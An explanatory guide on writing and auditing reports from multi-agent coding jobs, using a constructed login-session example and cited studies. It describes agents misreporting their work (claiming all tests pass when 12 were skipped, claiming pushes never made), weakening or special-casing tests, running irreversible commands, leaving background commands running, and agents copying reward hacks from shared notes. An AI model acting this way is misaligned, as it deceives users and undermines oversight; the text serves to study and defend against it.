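A report that included everything would hide the important facts among the trivial ones. Anthropic's advice to drop details that don't change what the reader does next is a workable rule. In the constructed job, the 12 skipped tests should make the user delay the release, so the agent should put them at the top. The names of the 214 tests that passed matter only if someone later finds a fault, so the agent can leave them in a saved log. The number of files that sub-agent A opened doesn't affect what the user does, so it can stay in the transcript.

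The test is harder to apply to a rare risk, because the agent often doesn't know the reader's circumstances. In the Django case from CTXGAP, the risk affected only sites with certain custom user accounts. One conditional sentence would let the owners of those sites recognise the problem and other readers skip it.

The lead agent should make this selection when it writes the report, since only it has both the user's remarks and all the return messages. Anthropic observes that Opus 5, when asked to report only serious bugs, may take the request literally and report less. It advises asking for everything and filtering afterwards. The same approach suits sub-agents, as long as their return messages don't overwhelm the lead agent.

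Instructions to keep reports short can make the model leave out facts the user needs. In the GPT-6 guide, OpenAI suggests forbidding unsolicited warnings about hypothetical risks. That is reasonable, and the model could still report the skipped tests, since they are a fact about this job. But OpenAI also suggests telling the model not to add what will remain unchanged. In the login-session job, phone sessions are supposed to stay the same length, and the user needs to know whether they have. A team that copies this instruction should make an exception for anything the user explicitly asked to preserve.

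A *layered report* puts the outcome and decisions first, the explanation below, and logs or other artefacts in separate files. It suits long jobs and reports with several readers, such as a manager who approves a release and a programmer who reviews the code. The top layer has to include every fact that could change a decision, because some readers will stop there.

Leaving a detail out until the user asks for it works well when the user is present and few other readers would need it, such as why the agent rejected another design. A longer report is better when the user would have no reason to ask. For example, a user who reads "All tests pass" won't think to ask about 12 tests that did not run unless the report mentions them. A longer report is also better when the agent has compacted its conversation, which makes its answers less reliable, or when the reader is a colleague who has only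 the report and can't ask the agent.

### The repaired report

Suppose that the lead agent in the constructed example delegated all three subtasks. B kept phone sessions at 30 days by writing the number into two files, and described this as temporary. C couldn't run 12 tests because the test database needs a password that only the user has. The lead agent then opened both files, reran the tests and searched the admin tools, where it found nothing relevant. Its report, also constructed, could read:

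> Login sessions on the web now take their length from the settings file, but on phones the length is still fixed, although you asked for it to be configurable. I recommend not releasing the change yet, because nobody has confirmed that people on phones stay logged in for 30 days. Twelve of the 226 tests did not run, including every test of session renewal on phones, because they need the test database and I don't have its password. The other 214 passed on the current version, commit `4f2a9c1`, and the full output is in `notes/test-output.txt`. To keep your 30-day rule on phones, the code has the number 30 written into `auth/session.py:48` and `mobile/renew.py:22`. This is a temporary workaround, and anyone who changes one number has to change the other. On the web, `SESSION_LENGTH_DAYS` is still 30, so nothing changes until you edit it. I assumed that a new value should apply only to people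 who log in after the change. Could you start the test database so that I can run the 12 tests? I also need to know whether you want to keep the fixed phone length or have me add a second setting for phones. I recommend the setting, which would remove the duplicated number.

The lead agent doesn't mention the sub-agents in the report, because it checked their work and the user's next step doesn't depend on who did it. If it had not rerun the tests, it would have needed to write that the count came from a sub-agent. It also leaves out the search of the admin tools, which found nothing the user has to act on.

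The new report is about 200 words, or roughly 270 tokens, which is less than twice the length of the 150-token original. The ratio of work to report falls from 1,200:1 to about 670:1, and the extra text takes perhaps half a minute to read. A user in a hurry can read only the first paragraph and the two requests, which together are shorter than the original.

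## Checking what was actually done

Even a report as full as that one is the lead agent's own account, and users often get a much shorter one. Suppose that in the constructed example of the login sessions the lead agent delegates all three subtasks, checks none of the results and writes:

> Login sessions now take their length from the settings file. Phone sessions stay at 30 days. All tests pass.

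In this version of the case, the user doesn't know about three problems. First, 12 of the 226 tests never ran. Second, sub-agent B kept phone sessions at 30 days by writing the number into the login code as a temporary workaround. Third, the workaround covers only the login. When the mobile app renews a session, `mobile/renew.py` takes the length from a shared value that now follows the settings file, so phone sessions will become shorter once the user chooses a shorter setting.

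The user can check the work in four steps: compare the request with the changed code, rerun the tests, trace each claim in the summary to a command and its output, and read the sub-agents' transcripts. Each step usually takes more effort than the one before. For a prototype, the first two may be enough.

### Comparing the request with the diff

A *diff* shows the lines that a job added and removed. Before opening it, the user can list what they asked for, including passing remarks. They can then look for the lines that satisfy each item. The list needs to come from the user's own messages, because one based on the assistant's report would have the same gaps.

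The diff should start from the last commit before the job, since the agent may have committed some of its work. The command `git status` lists new files that Git isn't tracking yet. Some edits may be outside the user's own checkout, because Anthropic lets developers run a Claude Code sub-agent in a *worktree*, a separate checkout of the repository.

The user should look at changes to the tests first. An agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it, marking it as skipped, or writing code that treats the test's inputs as a special case.

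In the constructed job, the diff is about 40 lines. One line shows the workaround: it sets the length to 30 for phones, with the comment "temporary". The renewal fault is harder to find because `mobile/renew.py` isn't in the diff, since B never edited it. But a user who has "phones keep 30 days" on their list will find only a line about login to support it, and can then find the renewal file with a text search for the shared value.

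### What a diff leaves out

Many coding agents submit their work as a pull request. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pull request doesn't show which files the agent read before editing, which commands it ran, or how it responded when tests failed.

A diff also shows only the final design. If B first wrote a separate setting for phones and dropped it after an error, the user can't tell, and may ask the next agent to try the same thing. Assumptions are hard to spot too. The new code has some effect on people already logged in, but the user can't tell from the code whether anyone chose it.

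A diff of the repository doesn't show changes made outside it. An agent may alter a database, install a package, change a cloud setting or post a comment. In 5,851 sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 commands that matched a pattern for irreversible actions. The pattern included forced pushes (which can overwrite shared history), hard resets (which discard uncommitted work) and recursive deletes (which remove whole folders). These commands made up only 0.3% of all tool calls, but there was an average of about one for every five sessions.

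According to Anthropic, a sub-agent working in the background can leave a command running after its turn ends. Files or outside systems may therefore change after the user has read the report. The user can inspect an outside system directly, but they need the record of commands to know which one to inspect.

### Rerunning the tests

The user should run all the tests on the version they intend to keep and compare how many passed, failed and were skipped with the counts from before the job. A lower total can mean that an agent deleted tests or that the test program no longer finds them. In the constructed job, the command prints "214 passed, 12 skipped", so the user learns within a minute or so that "All tests pass" was wrong.

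The agents can't run the 12 tests without the user's database password, so the user starts the database and runs them. All 12 pass, but the result is misleading because the new setting still has its default value of 30. That is the same as the old fixed length, so correct and faulty code behave the same way.

The user therefore has to set the session length to 7 days and run the tests again. Some web session tests now fail only because they were written for 30-day sessions. A test of renewal on phones also fails, but this one reveals a real fault, because phone sessions should last 30 days whatever the setting. A test of a new setting has to use a value other than the default to show whether the setting affects the right things.

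### Tracing each claim to a command

In the third step, the user looks for the command that supports each sentence of the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish two kinds of claim. An *action claim*, such as "I edited the login code", needs a link to the tool call that did it. An *outcome claim*, such as "the bug is fixed", needs a link to the action that verified it. Outcome claims made up 32% of the claims in their sessions.

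In one case, an agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no push, and its last commands only displayed the state of the local copy. Other reports gave exact counts, such as "modified 39 files", when the log showed a handful of edits. A user can often settle such claims faster by looking at the result than by reading the log, for example by checking whether the shared repository contains the changes or by using Git to count the modified files.

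In the constructed job, the only source in the lead agent's record for "Phone sessions stay at 30 days" is sub-agent B's return message, and the only source for "All tests pass" is sub-agent C's. To find out what B and C did, the user has to open their transcripts.

### Opening the sub-agents' transcripts

Claude Code keeps sub-agents' transcripts on the user's computer, in the folder `~/.claude/projects/{project}/{sessionId}/subagents/`. Each sub-agent has its own file, named after its ID, with one record per line. A user who doesn't know the ID can ask the lead agent for it. For 30 seconds after a background sub-agent finishes successfully, the user can also open its transcript from the `/tasks` list, which is quicker.

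Claude Code deletes the transcript files after 30 days by default. Users can change this period (`cleanupPeriodDays`) or copy the folder elsewhere. If the user in the constructed job first shortens the setting two months later, the transcripts that would explain the fault will probably be gone.

Compacting the main conversation doesn't affect these files. If a sub-agent's own conversation fills up and Claude Code compacts it, the transcript includes a marker with the number of tokens used up to that point. In an audit, the marker shows where the sub-agent began working partly from a summary.

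The three transcripts in the constructed job contain 180,000 tokens, which would take roughly nine hours to read, so searching them for specific terms is more practical. Searching C's transcript for "skipped" gives the names of the 12 tests. Searching B's for `renew.py` finds no call that opened the file. A's transcript does contain such a call, but A's return message lists only `auth/session.py`. The detail was therefore lost when A wrote its return message, and a better brief for B wouldn't have helped unless the lead agent had found the file some other way.

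Transcripts rarely include the model's full reasoning. Anthropic provides only summaries of Claude Fable 5's thinking. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found thinking text in only 11.5% of sessions, and the median entry was 40 characters long. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) report in *LEDGER* that Codex transcripts contain summaries of reasoning only in some cases. The user can therefore establish that A opened the renewal file and didn't mention it, but perhaps not why.

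Full reasoning text might not settle the question either. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed a developer who estimated that an agent's explanations of its own actions are wrong about 10% of the time, and said they sound just as confident when they are wrong. A transcript is much better evidence of which commands ran and what they printed. But if an agent runs a script that changes a database, the transcript may show only the command that started the script.

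The times below are estimates for the constructed job:

| What the user finds | Step that exposes it | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| The temporary workaround | Comparing the request with the diff | 5 minutes |
| The 12 skipped tests | Rerunning the tests | 1 minute, plus the time the tests take |
| Phone sessions that become shorter at renewal | Running the 12 tests with the database on and the setting at 7 | 15 minutes |
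| Why B missed the renewal file | Searching the transcripts of A and B | 20 minutes |

The first three steps are enough to decide whether to release the code. The fourth is worthwhile if the user wants to prevent the same mistake, or if an agent may have changed something outside the repository.

### How people check in practice

Developers often take shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 who used coding agents at work, 12 of them at one company, and identified four rules of thumb for reviewing finished work:

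- The agent's plan shows what it did.
- Passing tests show that the code is correct.
- A quick look at parts of the output will reveal problems.
- It is reasonable to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas.

The first rule is risky, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents dropped more than a quarter of their planned steps. Several of the developers recognised that the second depends on what the tests cover. The fourth removes checks where the developer is least able to notice a mistake. One developer instead read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while others checked prototypes much less.

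The developers also described having to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. A diff between the two versions makes this quicker but, as before, doesn't show whether a change in one file has altered the behaviour of another.

Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use the coding agent Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. The engineers paid close attention during planning, but less once Cline began producing long stretches of text. At the end they checked the Excel file but largely ignored the code. None could correctly say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first one did. Four people are too few to estimate how common this is. An engineer can review a script well without counting its functions, but would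 struggle to judge how it handles unusual files without understanding what it does.

A better display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies with 12 people each. An agent called Magentic-UI carried out tasks in a web browser, and people checked the result using a *trace*, a readable record of the agent's steps. In the first study, one task was to calculate the savings from an annual aquarium pass. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed.

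The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished job. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. People used each design on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But those who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a good reason to start an audit with the request instead of the agent's account of its steps.

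For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full trace. Each requirement was marked as met or unmet by the agent, with links to the supporting text and screenshots.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

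The new interface seemed to help people catch wrong answers faster, but it didn't clearly make them more accurate, and it made them more confident when they were wrong. With only 12 participants, the study was too small to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. Participants could also use the web, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces.

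The marks may help explain the extra confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account in the trace, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A coding assistant would create the same problem if it put a tick beside "tests pass" because C had reported it.

### Tools that link claims to evidence

Kim and colleagues built LEDGER to make the third step of the audit easier. It runs alongside an unmodified Codex session, copies the transcript and turns it into a layered graph. The lowest layer contains the messages, tool calls and results. A second layer groups these into units of work, such as a command with its output, and includes artefacts such as changed files and tables. A third layer groups these units into phases, such as planning, editing and validation.

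Labelled links connect the parts. For example, a "produces" link runs from a command to the file it created, and a "checked by" link runs from a change to the test that checked it. A reviewer can start from a claim in the final answer, follow its "supports" links back to the work behind it, and open the original output. In the constructed job, a graph that included C's transcript could connect "All tests pass" to the output that lists 12 skipped tests. A graph of the lead agent's transcript alone would stop at C's message.

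The layers aren't equally reliable. Ordinary software extracts the lowest layer from the transcript by fixed rules. A language model groups the records and draws the links between them, so it may connect a claim to a test that doesn't establish it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and keep the original records available. Their evidence consists of two worked examples, a data analysis and a coding task. The results for Magentic-UI suggest that it would be useful to measure next how many errors reviewers catch with the graph, and how confident they are when they miss one.

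Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention two related tools. HANSEL extracts evidence from the records of web agents so that people can check it interactively. TRACER has the agent record the source of each claim as it writes, so that no one has to reconstruct it later. The two researchers also suggest that an interface could mark every claimed outcome that has no verifying action in the log. Unlike a row of green ticks, which highlights apparent successes, this would draw users' attention to the gaps.

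### Logs for outside researchers

Researchers need many transcripts to measure how often agents' reports differ from the work they did, and most transcripts stay on private computers. GitHub, however, runs coding agents on its own servers and displays their logs for public repositories. Richards and colleagues collected 635,886 of these sessions from 40,565 repositories, dating from May 2025 to September 2026. The logs contain 75.6 million entries, including prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and their results.

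The collection includes failed sessions and work that never became part of a project. In this respect it improves on the collection by Baumann and colleagues that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, which favours successful work because it covers only developers who installed a recording tool and committed its records. With the new data, a researcher could find every session in which the agent wrote that all tests passed, then check whether it ran any tests and how many it skipped. Terminal commands, which would include most test runs, make up 37.4% of the 28.5 million tool calls.

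The data are less suitable for comparing products, because GitHub's own Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs and a quarter of the sessions have no model listed. The collection also lacks the commits, so a researcher would have to get the code changes from the logs or from GitHub. Delegation to sub-agents belongs to a mixed group of less common tool calls that make up under 3% of the total. That group still contains several hundred thousand calls, so the collection may include enough delegated work to study.

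### Giving the checking to another agent

Many users ask the agent to check its own work. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar project. The developers who most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time running tests from the command line themselves. One of them, who asked for a check in 29.5% of prompts, produced code that passed 112 of 136 tests, more than most of the others' code did. But this developer scored zero when asked to explain the code and admitted, "I didn't really look at any files." The sample is too small to show that asking for checks makes people check less.

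For long jobs with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic prefers to have fresh sub-agents check the work. It says they "tend to outperform self-critique" but gives no figures. It suggests having them compare the work with the specification at set intervals. Their briefs need to include the user's requirements.

The verifier's verdict is also a return message. "No problems found" could come from an agent that ran every test or from one that only skimmed the diff. A form like the one for C's test results would help here, listing each requirement and the command that checked it. The user can then rerun one or two of the commands instead of repeating the whole audit.

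In the constructed job, a good verifier could find the renewal fault by searching for every use of the shared value. It couldn't run the 12 database tests, because it doesn't have the password either. It should mark the tests as not run, and the user would still have to run them.

Anthropic also describes a reviewer that starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds. This can remove false alarms, but it doesn't help with problems the reviewer missed, because those never get a verifier. The user also normally sees the verifiers' evidence only through the top-level reviewer's summary.

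Like sub-agent C, a verifier shouldn't edit the code. Anthropic's example of a read-only reviewer has no editing tools, but it can run terminal commands, which can also change files. To prevent this, a developer can set Claude Code to run a script before each command that blocks it if it would write to a file.

The best way to test a verifier is to give it work with known faults. A team could restore the renewal fault in a copy of the project, run the verifier several times and count how often it finds the problem. The team should also run it on a correct version, since a verifier that reports a fault every time would otherwise get a perfect score.

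### Checkers that see other agents' work

Agents that share notes can learn bad habits from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade special code for particular test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

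In the main team experiment, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code that labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Any code that passed the visible tests was accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer assigned the labels and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read it (34%) also cheated. It is hard to tell how many cheated because of what they had read. In another experiment, 6% of agents with an empty record cheated, compared with 44% of agents working alone who were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

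This doesn't show that seeing bad work makes verifiers lenient. The agents that copied cheats had a task they couldn't complete honestly and a record of a method that worked, whereas a verifier has no such task. The only reviewer in the study was very strict, and Vaid didn't test what happens when a reviewer first reads other reviewers' approvals. The label did strongly affect the workers, though. Their copying fell from 96% to 68% when they read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance. A verifier might also give weight to the word "accepted", so it is sensible to let each verifier write its verdict before it sees anyone else's.

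If the verifier rejects a bad solution but its code stays in the shared notes, the next sub-agent may still copy it. Vaid hasn't yet tested whether removing the code stops the copying. When an honest teammate warned agents about a cheat, 20% of them cheated if the record didn't yet show it as accepted, compared with 82% if it did. The lead agent should therefore wait for the verifier's verdict before marking a subtask as done in a file that other sub-agents read.

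Fresh context also reduced cheating. When agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had come with an empty record.

Behaviour also differed between models. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a team shouldn't assume that one company's models all behave the same way.
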